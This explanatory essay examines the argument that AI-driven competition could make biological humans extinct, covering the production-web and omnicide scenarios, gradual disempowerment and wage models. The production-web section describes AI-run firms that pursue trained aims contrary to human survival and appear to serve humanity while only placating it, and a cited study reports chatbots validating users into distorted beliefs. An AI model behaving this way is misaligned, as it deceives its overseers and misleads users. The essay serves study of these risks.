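# The argument that AI and nanotechnology will end biological humanity as a side effect of what people want

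## What exactly is being claimed?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect biological humans to die out without anyone deciding that they should. People want wealth, security, health and convenience. Machines increasingly supply these better or more cheaply than people can, and a firm or government that keeps people in jobs that machines do better loses ground to its rivals. On this view, machines eventually run enough of mining, manufacturing, transport and administration that industry can maintain itself and grow without human work. Such industry does not need farmland or breathable air, and unless somebody with power insists on preserving them, its expansion uses up or spoils what human bodies depend on. If nobody halts the process in time, the last people die as a side effect of many choices that each seemed sensible to the people who made them.

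As a list of premises:

1. People want things that machines will come to supply better or more cheaply than other people can.
2. Firms, states and AIs that hand more work and more decisions to machines outcompete those that hand over less.
3. The resulting machine economy, meaning industries run by AI and robots, eventually sustains and enlarges itself without human workers or customers.
4. Its growth takes the land, energy and materials that human bodies need, or ruins the air, water and climate they live in.
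5. Nobody stops it in time.

The conclusion needs all five. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 33% for the conclusion. At 95% each the figure is 77%, and at 50% each it is 3%. (These figures cover this route alone. A war or an engineered plague could kill everyone even if the chain broke at the first link.)

Economists have modelled a narrow form of premise 2. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), several identical firms each choose what share of their workers to replace with AI. Workers spend part of their wages on what the firms sell, so every layoff costs all the firms some revenue. When every task is equally easy to automate, each firm still replaces its whole workforce, although all of them would earn more by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a voluntary pact fails because each firm gains by breaking it, whatever the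 others do. The model covers jobs and profits in one sector, not human survival, but it shows that firms can foresee a result none of them wants and still compete their way to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises a similar worry about influence. People might voluntarily and gradually hand influence over to AI systems more competent than they are, and competition might drive automation forward whether or not it leaves people better off.

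Jedlička (2026) directly attacks premise 5 in *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička argues that recent accounts of gradual decline include plenty of feedback that worsens each harm and none that counteracts it, so in these accounts society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past technologies met organised resistance, and people changed course partly because of what they expected a technology to do.

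The argument needs premise 4 to reach extinction. Without it, the other premises lead to a world in which people have lost control but are still alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that extinction requires a separate argument. People live in scattered places, rely on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt, so a process that wrecks the world's institutions would still need some further mechanism to eliminate every survivor.

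### What counts as extinction

Biological human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, even if digital or altered successors exist. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a catastrophe that killed billions would not meet this definition. The loss of all human fertility would not meet it either until the last person died.

Three other outcomes are easy to confuse with biological extinction. Civilizational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the organisation, industry and technology that sustain global society. People survive it and may or may not rebuild. Disempowerment leaves people alive, perhaps numerous and comfortable, but no longer able to control resources or events. In replacement, humanity's place is taken by altered descendants or by uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers. Replacement amounts to biological extinction only if no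 unaltered people remain. In the case of altered descendants, it also depends on how much a species can change and still count as the same species.

The same future can be judged in opposite ways depending on the definition used. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a different test from the biological one. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. Some possible worlds compare as follows under the two tests.

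| World | Biological human extinction? | Existential catastrophe by Bostrom's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered survivors who never regain advanced technology | No | Yes |
| Healthy, prosperous people with no say in anything, permanently | No | Yes, if this drastically limits what humanity can become |
| Contented uploads and no living human bodies | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Automatic factories and no minds of any kind | Yes | Yes |

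The third row is the hardest to settle. Bostrom assumes that a successful upload keeps the original person's memories, skills, values and consciousness, so a world of contented uploads could count as humanity flourishing. Gregory Paul and Earl Cox took that side in their book *Beyond Humanity*. They expected "a better and more competitive organism" to crowd people out, but denied that this would be the end of humanity. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes them and disagrees. It argues that a mind that thinks far faster, forgets nothing and senses the world through different organs would have very little in common with the embodied person it came from, and that uploading might well be the death of the self. If so, the contented uploads would be different people from the originals, who would be dead.

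Two forecasters can therefore agree on every event of the next century and still disagree about whether humanity survives it. Even an optimist may predict biological extinction.

### Intent, indifference and side effects

The argument concerns deaths that follow as a side effect of many actors' ordinary aims. A side effect is a result of an action that was neither its aim nor its means, such as the exhaust fumes from delivering parcels. Two other scenarios fall outside the argument. In the first, a state, a sect or an AI wants people dead. In the second, a single powerful actor kills through indifference. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, which somebody tells to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, and the person who asked dies in the process.

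*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives the fullest short story of this kind. It sorts AI-caused human extinctions and near-extinctions by whether anyone intended to kill. In its unintentional case, robots become the world's main producers and consumers, and people shrink to a small minority of both customers and voters. In region after region, farming then earns less than covering the same land with solar panels and other equipment for machines. Food runs short, and in some places pollution rises that is poisonous to people but harmless to machines. People protest, but they lack the money or votes to force a change, and within a few years of the end of agriculture most of those who remain have starved. Machines in the story also kill violent protesters as pests, so not every death is unintended, but hunger causes most of them.

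Better goals would fix an indifferent superintelligence, but harm from people's ordinary aims needs a different remedy. In the farmland story, every machine might do exactly what its owner asks, and most owners might be fond of humanity, but the food could still run out because nobody controls the machines' combined effect. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, also denies that technical work on obedient AI would solve the problem, but on the different grounds that some of the people giving the orders will be roughly indifferent to human survival, or even opposed to it. People can foresee a side effect, as drivers do with exhaust fumes, and Critch expects a minority to see extinction coming and tolerate it.

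Critch and Tsimerman consider only killing, so they leave out falling birth rates. This matters because a population that prefers digital life or machine company to raising children could disappear without losing any farmland. That route to extinction does not depend on premise 4. In 2002, Bostrom thought it unlikely that humanity would collectively stop reproducing, and he also ruled out gradual loss of fertility and the build-up of air pollution as serious extinction risks.

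### The comparison with other species

The standard analogy is the extinction of animals through loss of habitat. A farmer who clears rainforest for oil palms has nothing against orangutans. The farmer wants an income, and shoppers want cheap cooking oil. If enough farmers do this, they can wipe out a species that most of them would have been glad to keep. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes at length from a 1998 book in which the roboticist Hans Moravec drew a related comparison. When a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north displaced almost all the marsupials of the south. Moravec expected superior robots in a completely free market to do the same to people, much as people have done to "countless species".

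The analogy works well as an answer to "why would machines bother to kill us?", since the farmer never set out to kill anything. It works much less well as a forecast, because people start out with all the property and all the votes and build the machines to serve them, whereas orangutans had no control over the plantation or the land law. Moravec conceded much of this, accepting that governments can tax robot industries and keep people in comfort on the proceeds, perhaps for a long while. Loss of habitat also falls hardest on animals with small ranges and narrow diets. People are more like rats, which do fine in cities, since they live from the Arctic to the equator on almost any food. Even the marsupials only partly fit the analogy, because opossums survived the northern invasion and one species now lives across much of the United States. People also sometimes make real sacrifices to protect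 a species, which no account of pure competition would predict. So the analogy lends support to premise 4, by showing that growth can destroy a species without malice, but almost none to premise 5.

### The technologies

The AI systems that matter most to the argument are agents. Sienicki and Sienicki contrast a system that answers a question and stops with an agent, which chooses its own intermediate steps, acts, checks the result and continues without approval at every stage. In late 2026, agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Agents are weaker at open-ended work, and they still depend on people to build their chips, run their power stations and repair both. So premise 1 is already partly true, but premise 3 is still a prediction.

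Economists class AI with steam power and electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most industries, keeps improving and prompts new inventions. An argument about the whole economy needs a technology with that reach. Weavers who lost their work to power looms could look for other trades, but the worry is that AI may also learn the trades displaced workers would turn to.

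Molecular nanotechnology, by contrast, does not yet exist. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* defines it as thorough, inexpensive control of the structure of matter, molecule by molecule. Drexler (2023), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, an updated edition of a 1986 book, illustrates its appeal by noting that the atoms in soil, air and water make ripe strawberries when arranged differently. All technology arranges atoms, but present methods are primitive. The proposed machines would put each molecule where the design requires it, and could build copies of themselves.

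People would have ordinary reasons to want nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology* presents it as a way to make high-quality products at low cost with little harm to the environment. Bostrom writes that mature nanotechnology could produce bacteria-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on dirt or other organic matter. None of the five premises strictly requires nanotechnology, but it would make premises 3 and 4 easier to satisfy, since a machine economy that can build nearly anything from common materials needs fewer people and can grow faster.

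### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than computers. In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler applied the theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that people keep the useful designs and drop the rest, so machines evolve by human selection, which works faster than natural selection. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

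Butler did not expect the successors to kill anyone. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines would treat them kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, make new machines. In the letter, Butler recognizes that this protection lasts only until machines can reproduce by themselves, which he thought they might one day manage, since human interest "lies in that direction". That is premise 3, with premise 1 as its motive. He closes, perhaps half in jest, by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if people find they cannot do this, their servitude has already begun.

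*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) surveys the literature and finds similar fears in every decade from the 1910s to the 2000s. Drexler's 1986 book introduced self-replicating molecular machines to general readers and made early proposals for developing them safely. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec looked forward to a "postbiological" world belonging to humanity's artificial offspring. His 1998 book added an economic mechanism, in which competing robot industries raise the prices of matter, energy and space beyond what humans can afford. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, considered robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together and warned that small advances, each sensible in itself, add up to great danger.

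Two years later Bostrom separated sudden "bangs" from slow "whimpers", in which a civilization of enhanced successors gradually evolves away from everything people value. In 2024 Critch named the economic version "industrial dehumanization", in which industry is automated step by step until the economy no longer needs or supports people. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a machine-learning conference paper, widened the concern from the economy to culture and the state. They fear that all three serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought, the same dependence Butler was counting on to protect people in 1863.

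## How could reasonable wants lead to an outcome nobody wants?

A fishing fleet can ruin a fishery that every skipper wants to keep. A skipper who lands an extra tonne of cod keeps all the money from it, while the whole fleet shares the loss of breeding fish. A skipper who holds back mostly leaves more cod for the others. Under premises 1 and 2, machines create the same problem. Whoever hands a job or a decision to a machine gets the saving, while everyone shares the harm, and those who decline lose business to those who accept.

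### Two firms

Suppose two haulage firms, A and B, each make $10 million a year with people running them. A firm that hands its management to AI adds $4 million to its own profit, because it saves wages and decides faster. But every handover also costs each of the two firms $3 million in lost sales, as layoffs do in *The AI Layoff Trap*. The yearly profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over to AI |
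|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 11 |
| **A hands over to AI** | A 11, B 7 | A 8, B 8 |

If B keeps its people, A makes $11 million by handing over and $10 million by holding back. If B hands over, A makes $8 million by handing over and $7 million by holding back. Either way A gains $1 million by handing over, and the same goes for B. So both firms hand over, even though they understand the situation, and each ends up $2 million poorer than when it started.

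The trap exists because a handover earns a firm $4 million, which is more than its own $3 million share of the damage but less than the $6 million total. If a hundred firms shared the same $6 million, each would bear only $60,000 of the damage from its own handover and would have an even stronger incentive to go ahead. The firms don't count the losses of the people who used to work there. Competition can also remove a firm that refuses on principle. If each firm owes its bank $7.5 million a year out of these profits, a firm that holds back alone goes bankrupt, and its automated rival takes its customers.

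The result would be better if each handover cost each firm $1 million instead of $3 million. Both firms would then automate and make $12 million each, which is closer to how most past automation turned out. If the cost stayed at $3 million, a fine of $2 million per handover would keep people in charge at both firms. Without a fine, two firms that expect to deal with each other for decades might still hold back for fear of retaliation, though this gets harder with thousands of firms and newcomers who have promised nothing. The example shows that a trap is possible, but whether AI creates one depends on how large the shared damage is and whether anyone can enforce a rule.

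In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe several pressures that would push employers to hand work over to AI. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing. Employers of people must also deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and few comparable rules or taxes apply to AI. The last pressure is partly self-fulfilling. When a trade looks likely to be automated, fewer people train for it and firms spend less on teaching it, so employers later need the machines because they can find few skilled people to hire.

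The damage may also appear late. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which the first companies and politicians to rely on AI do well, which encourages their competitors to copy them. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Officials may find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

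### Drifting into dependence

In the haulage example, either firm could rehire its managers next year. Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, gave an older argument for how that option might disappear. Joy came across the passage in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years, and one gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy calls Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it.

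Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. In his account, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Meanwhile society grows more complicated, until no human being can make the decisions that keep it running. By then people depend on the machines so completely that turning them off "would amount to suicide". The machines are in effective control, without people having surrendered power on purpose or machines having seized it.

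Dependence alone does not prove this. A large city would be in desperate trouble within weeks if it permanently lost electricity, but that does not put the power stations in control of the city. Engineers understand the grid and can rebuild it piece by piece without cutting off the supply. Kaczynski's conclusion therefore rests on his claim that people will no longer be able to make the decisions themselves, and so cannot judge or redirect what the machines do.

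The drift passage also stops short of extinction, leaving humanity at the mercy of machines whose behaviour Kaczynski says nobody can guess. He discusses extinction in the alternative case, where a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity, and a gentler one might lower the birth rate until the masses died out. But either act would be deliberate, and the elite would survive.

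### Why institutions serve people, and when they might stop

Kaczynski does not explain why a system that people depend on would come to neglect them. Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason. They think people keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with human interests in two ways. People steer these systems openly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to run, so one that badly neglects people tends to fail. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may have more effect than open steering, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

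In the United States economy, for example, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and workers' pay has accounted for about 60% for over a century. Coffee shops open because people have money for coffee, and people have money mainly because somebody needs their work. If machines do the work, wages no longer supply that money. The loss of wages may also come with little warning. In one simplified simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise through the early stages of automation and collapse only shortly before it is complete.

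States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing recruits had good reason to build schools and widen the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, where this dependence is already weak because the government needs little tax from its citizens. It takes less notice of them and buys the loyalty of the elite and the army. A state funded by AI profits could go further and automate the army.

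Oil states provide useful but mixed evidence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait have much less say over who governs them, yet they are rich and their governments look after them. So when a state doesn't depend on its taxpayers, people can lose power and still survive, at least while humans run the state.

Culture is the least obvious of the three. Ideas and customs have always needed human minds to carry them, so an ideology that destroyed its believers usually disappeared with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users publicised it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in AI systems from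 other companies. Sydney did little harm, but the worry is that a damaging set of ideas could spread between machines even after it had ruined the people who held it.

People might hope to use one of these systems to repair another. For example, a government could tax the machine economy and pay everyone an income. People could then buy coffee again, but they would depend on the state's goodwill, because they would live on its payments and it would no longer need their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can meanwhile spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and win rules that increase their profits further.

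Kulveit and colleagues accept that these links can carry good influences as well as bad ones. A healthy state, for example, can restrain a harmful industry. The argument for a downward spiral therefore also has to assume that all three systems come under pressure to replace people at about the same time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is likely because AI offers companies higher profits, governments an edge over rival states and lonely people a patient companion. The same technology creates the pressure in each case, which makes the assumption reasonable but does not settle how strong the pressure will be.

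Kulveit and colleagues write little about how disempowerment would lead to death. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. People could move from the first to the second if machine industries bid up the price of land and energy, or if suppliers stopped maintaining the farms, pipes and warehouses that only people need. If people lost enough power, they might be unable to feed or protect themselves at all. Kulveit and colleagues call extinction a plausible result but don't explain how the last scattered survivors would die. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on extinction, because they count permanent powerlessness as an existential catastrophe even if everybody lives.

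### The production web

In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch describes a scenario that begins with competing software companies selling an assistant for managers. The assistant ends up doing nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that make little use of it fall behind. Largely automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade with one another and with robotic workshops that can build almost anything. Eventually this group of firms, which Critch calls the production web, needs nothing from outside itself.

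At first people benefit. The last employees leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. The low prices make it hard to take the companies to court, because cases under American competition law depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the businesses still serve humanity or merely placate it. By the time people are certain that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too essential to everyday life, for anyone to close them. The companies then gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

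Critch tells the story three times, and every version ends in the same place. In one, machines replace engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, so the strict ones relax their rules or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who still arrive even if one wanders off or the leader changes. If competition works like that, fixing or closing one company will not help much because another will take its place, so people also need to reduce the pressure to compete. However, Critch wrote all three endings himself, so their agreement illustrates his idea but does not test it.

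The story involves misaligned AI as well as market competition. The companies' real aims are whatever their training happened to produce, and these turn out not to match what people want. An automated company that faithfully served its shareholders would be just as fast and would trade in the same network, but the proceeds would go to people, who would presumably object to the loss of their oxygen.

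Critch's industrial dehumanization can happen even if the machines obey. In the summary that Kulveit and colleagues quote, humanity dies of pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all of these. Critch expects the minority who tolerate extinction to become powerful enough to overrule the shareholders who object, so he wants to strengthen industries that exist to serve people, such as healthcare and farming. Without that minority or misaligned AI, it is much less clear why the owners of the machines would let the process continue until it killed them too.

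### From office chatbots to abandoned farmland

Critch and Tsimerman tell a story of unintended omnicide, the killing of all or nearly all people. In their story, many industries use language models for business correspondence by 2026. The models are so much cleverer and more patient than human staff that customers who reach a person ask for a machine instead. From 2027, humanoid robots do laundry, accounts and deliveries, and professionals need one to keep up at work. In big cities, perhaps one in fifty human-shaped figures on the street is a robot.

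People make friends with their robots, which listen well and keep secrets. By 2028 or 2029 the public is debating whether robots are conscious, and many robots argue that they are, because people have trained or asked them to. More and more places give certain robots the same legal rights as people, and some ban owning intelligent robots on the grounds that it is slavery. Politicians come close to promising that they will do whatever their AI advisers recommend. Economic results improve, and some countries let AIs stand for office.

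In the story, robots enter the workforce in 2030 as legal persons. They belong to unions, promise to give their earnings to charity, and pay small dividends to the people who made them. They soon do almost all the remaining paid work, and the only people who still matter economically are the few who own robots in places that still allow it. Share prices rise because of industries in which robots serve other robots. The story ends as already described, with solar panels on the fields and people too poor and outnumbered to get the farms back.

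Hardly anyone in this story behaves badly before the last stage. People give robots rights out of compassion and elect AI politicians because the results are good. Critch and Tsimerman offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast. They say its events are avoidable, and that they wrote it because people who hear that AI might cause extinction often ask how. Its dates already look too early, since it has robot assistants starting to become commonplace in 2027.

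Some steps in the story are weak even as illustration. The robots have promised their earnings to charity, and it is hard to see why none of that money buys food for starving people. The story also relies on legislatures giving robots the vote. If they never did, human voters would keep their majority and could forbid converting farmland. A defender could replace either step, for example by having automated companies buy political influence instead of having robots vote, but would then have to explain why people put up with that.

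### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička thinks reasonable wants would not lead to an outcome nobody wants, or at least not quietly. He criticizes the accounts given by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller AI harms piling up until society collapses. He accuses both of technological determinism, which means treating technology as if it develops under its own momentum. Expectations alone can change events: a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. A forecast of disaster can instead frighten people into preventing it.

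Jedlička calls a sufficiently large reaction of this kind a "social singularity", a break in social and political life set off by people's expectations of advanced AI. It may come before the technology does, and change or stop it. Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Recent opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to win rules on its use. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of China's economy.

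The history of resistance is less encouraging than it first looks. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters had strong bargaining power because the studios needed scripts. A strike works by withholding labour that somebody needs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need. They also expect automated surveillance and policing to make protest easier to stop. The timing of resistance therefore matters, because people have far more bargaining power while employers and governments still depend on them.

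Differences between countries would not necessarily prevent this outcome either. A cautious country might preserve a society that works for people, but it would have to hold out against stronger economies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the strongest economies could then be the ones whose citizens have the least power.

Jedlička concedes that a government might crush a revolt and come out stronger, and that AI companies, their employees and people attached to AI companions might form a movement in favour of the machines. Societies have often escaped technological traps before, but he acknowledges that only survivors are around to notice, and that AI could be harder to escape. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden eruption. His critique gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth and unopposed, but it offers no way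 to work out whether the opposition would win, and a violent struggle over AI could itself be deadly.

### Would the machines warn their owners?

Another objection is that people will have excellent advice. If AI systems are honest and do what their owners want, a shareholder about to vote on giving a company's AI full control can ask it what will happen to shareholders. If it answers that shareholders will lose everything, the shareholder will vote no out of self-interest. 80,000 Hours lists this among the main reasons to think the problem may solve itself.

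*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique of Kulveit and colleagues, goes further and denies that handing decisions to AI is necessarily a loss. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. An aligned AI might handle difficult problems so much better that people ended up with more effective control over their situation, and refusing its help could be a grave mistake. Its guess is that catastrophe by this route is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

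Good advice does not remove the trap, though. An honest adviser to haulage firm A would explain that automation will leave both firms poorer but still recommend it, because A does better by automating whatever B does. The advice helps only if somebody can hold both firms to an agreement not to automate. Insisting on human control may also be a handicap. A team that tells its AI to win while keeping people in charge has fewer options than a team that just tells its AI to win. If people take days to meet and a rival's AI decides in seconds, the slower firm could go out of business.

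Companies and ministries will also run many of these AI advisers for their own purposes, and an AI that serves a ministry well may not tell citizens how to take power back from it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people their own AI delegates that can argue for their interests at machine speed. But they still hold that making each AI do what its designers intend is not enough, because nobody controls the combined effect, as in the farmland story.

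These replies work better against the claim that people in general will keep their power than against the claim that some people will. After both haulage firms automate, their owners still have $8 million a year each. Rich and well-advised owners would surely spend some of that money on keeping food and clean air for themselves. The result might be terrible for everyone else, but humanity would not be extinct if a small ruling class survived. Extinction would require competition so destructive that even the winners could not protect themselves from it, or winners who are AIs or people who do not mind dying out.

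The objection also assumes that people will use their advisers to think more clearly. There is some evidence on how they use today's advisers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations between ordinary users and the chatbot Claude over one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment in a narrower, personal sense, in which someone comes to believe false things, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to do each kind of harm.

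Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In the typical bad case, the user looked for agreement, the AI supplied it rather than inventing a falsehood, and the user built on the answer. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had written, and regretted it immediately.

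Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. If users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them and decides for them, a company that trains its chatbot to push back risks losing them to a competitor. The ratings also weaken the hope that AI advisers will deliver unwelcome warnings, at least when companies train them to win short-term approval.

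The study does not show that humanity is losing control of anything. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They found signs of actual harm less often, with distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably minimums, since people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed, and the researchers could not determine what caused the rise. The AI grader came within one level of the human grade over 95% of the time, but that is easier to do on a scale with only four levels. The researchers could see only single conversations with one company's product, so they could not track anyone's income, vote or influence over the following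 years.

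## Would competition price people out of food, land and energy?

Hans Moravec thought robots could wipe people out simply by outbidding them for matter, energy and space. People need all three to stay alive, and in the passage Joy quotes, those who cannot afford them are "squeezed out of existence".

Moravec conceded that taxes on the robot industries could delay this. He thought people's main job in the 21st century would be to keep those industries cooperative by passing laws that made them "nice", but he still expected robots to replace humanity eventually.

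People would die this way only if their work became worth less than the food, land and energy they need, and they also ran out of other income, such as rent, dividends and state benefits.

### What work is worth when a machine can do it

Nobody who can rent a machine for $20 a day will pay a person $100 a day to do the same job equally well. Once machines can do every job, the cost of the machine therefore sets a ceiling on every wage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where the ceiling would settle. He assumes that somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the paid work people do, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. The ceiling is then:

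highest possible wage = computing power that would replace the worker × what each unit of it could earn elsewhere

If it takes 50 units of computing to replace a bookkeeper, and each unit could earn $400 a year doing something else, no bookkeeper earns more than $20,000 a year. Pay does not drop to zero, because a person who does the books frees those 50 units for other work, but it stops rising with the economy. In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take on all the kinds of work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. People may keep some other jobs to themselves, such as live performance, but only because the pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

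Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a town that banned AI and worked as people did before AGI, they would produce as much per head as the old economy paid in wages. If they had been adding less than that outside the town, their move would raise total output, and in an efficient economy they would already have moved. So average pay outside the town must be at least the old wage.

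But the town needs land and has to compete with the machines for it. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if land or energy is scarce. He adds that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that people's combined income from wages and land would still rise because people also own the land. A rise in combined income would be little help to workers who own no land.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds the scarcity in. He uses a standard formula for output:

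Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (human or machine), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, and each is the share of income that goes to that input. Suppose, for illustration, that labour gets 60%, capital 30% and land 10%, and that machines multiply both labour and capital by 1,000 while land stays the same. Output rises about 500-fold, so output per worker halves, and so does the wage. The rent on each hectare rises 500-fold. An American earning $60,000 could previously rent 150 hectares of cropland at $400 each. That person now earns $30,000 and, at $200,000 a hectare, can rent 0.15 hectares.

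Better technology across the board would not let people rent more land with their wages. If A doubles, the wage recovers to $60,000, but the rent doubles too, so a year's pay still rents 0.15 hectares. Only inventions that let people live off less land, or that make machines less dependent on land, would change the ratio.

Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years but not forever, because progress has physical limits. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages could also fall early if companies can build AI workers much faster than the railways and factories those workers need.

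In the past, when wages fell below what a labourer needed to survive, workers died, labour became scarce and wages recovered. Machines that can replace labourers prevent this recovery, since it is profitable to run them at any wage that covers their power and upkeep. The population could also shrink without a famine, because couples who cannot afford a home with room for children might have one child or none. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are guesses, and they already allow for laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer human service.

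For work that software can do, the ceiling on wages is falling fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of the research group's reports, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 to do by machine today would cost $77 next year and about $6 the year after. However, Epoch AI measured performance in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the trend may not apply to robots that mend roofs. It also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using more efficient ones. The world has more than three billion workers, so there will still be too few agents using the best models to set every wage.

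### Does comparative advantage protect people?

A common reply is that people will keep their jobs even if machines do everything better. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, introduces the idea with a common comparison of people to ants. An AGI might gain from trading even with creatures that small and weak, because its own time has other valuable uses.

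Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or tend 10 gardens in a day, while a person can write one report or tend one garden. The AI gives up 100 reports for each garden it tends, and the person gives up one. If the person gardens, the AI writes, and they trade at any price between 1 and 100 reports per garden, both are better off than if they did everything for themselves.

How much a human gardener can earn depends on how plentiful AIs are. If they are scarce and a day of AI time costs $2,000, a report costs $2 and an AI gardener costs $200 per garden, so a person who tends one garden a day can charge up to $200. If companies build AIs until a day of AI time costs only the $2 it takes to run one, a report costs a fifth of a cent and the person can charge at most 20 cents. A day of gardening still buys 100 reports, while the person could write only one in that time, so they still have a comparative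 advantage in gardening. But if food costs $3 a day, the gardener can't earn enough to eat.

Comparative advantage guarantees that trade beats not trading, but as Barnett points out, it does not guarantee a living wage. It also does not reserve any job for people. Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is vastly bigger than the other, the bigger one makes both goods and its costs set the price. The human gardener's only other protection is a plot of land, because someone who has one can turn down the 20 cents and grow potatoes instead.

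Something like this happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and roughly 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull a plough as well as ever, but a tractor did the work for less than it cost to keep them, so farmers stopped breeding them. Like the orangutans, though, the horses had no property or votes to protect them.

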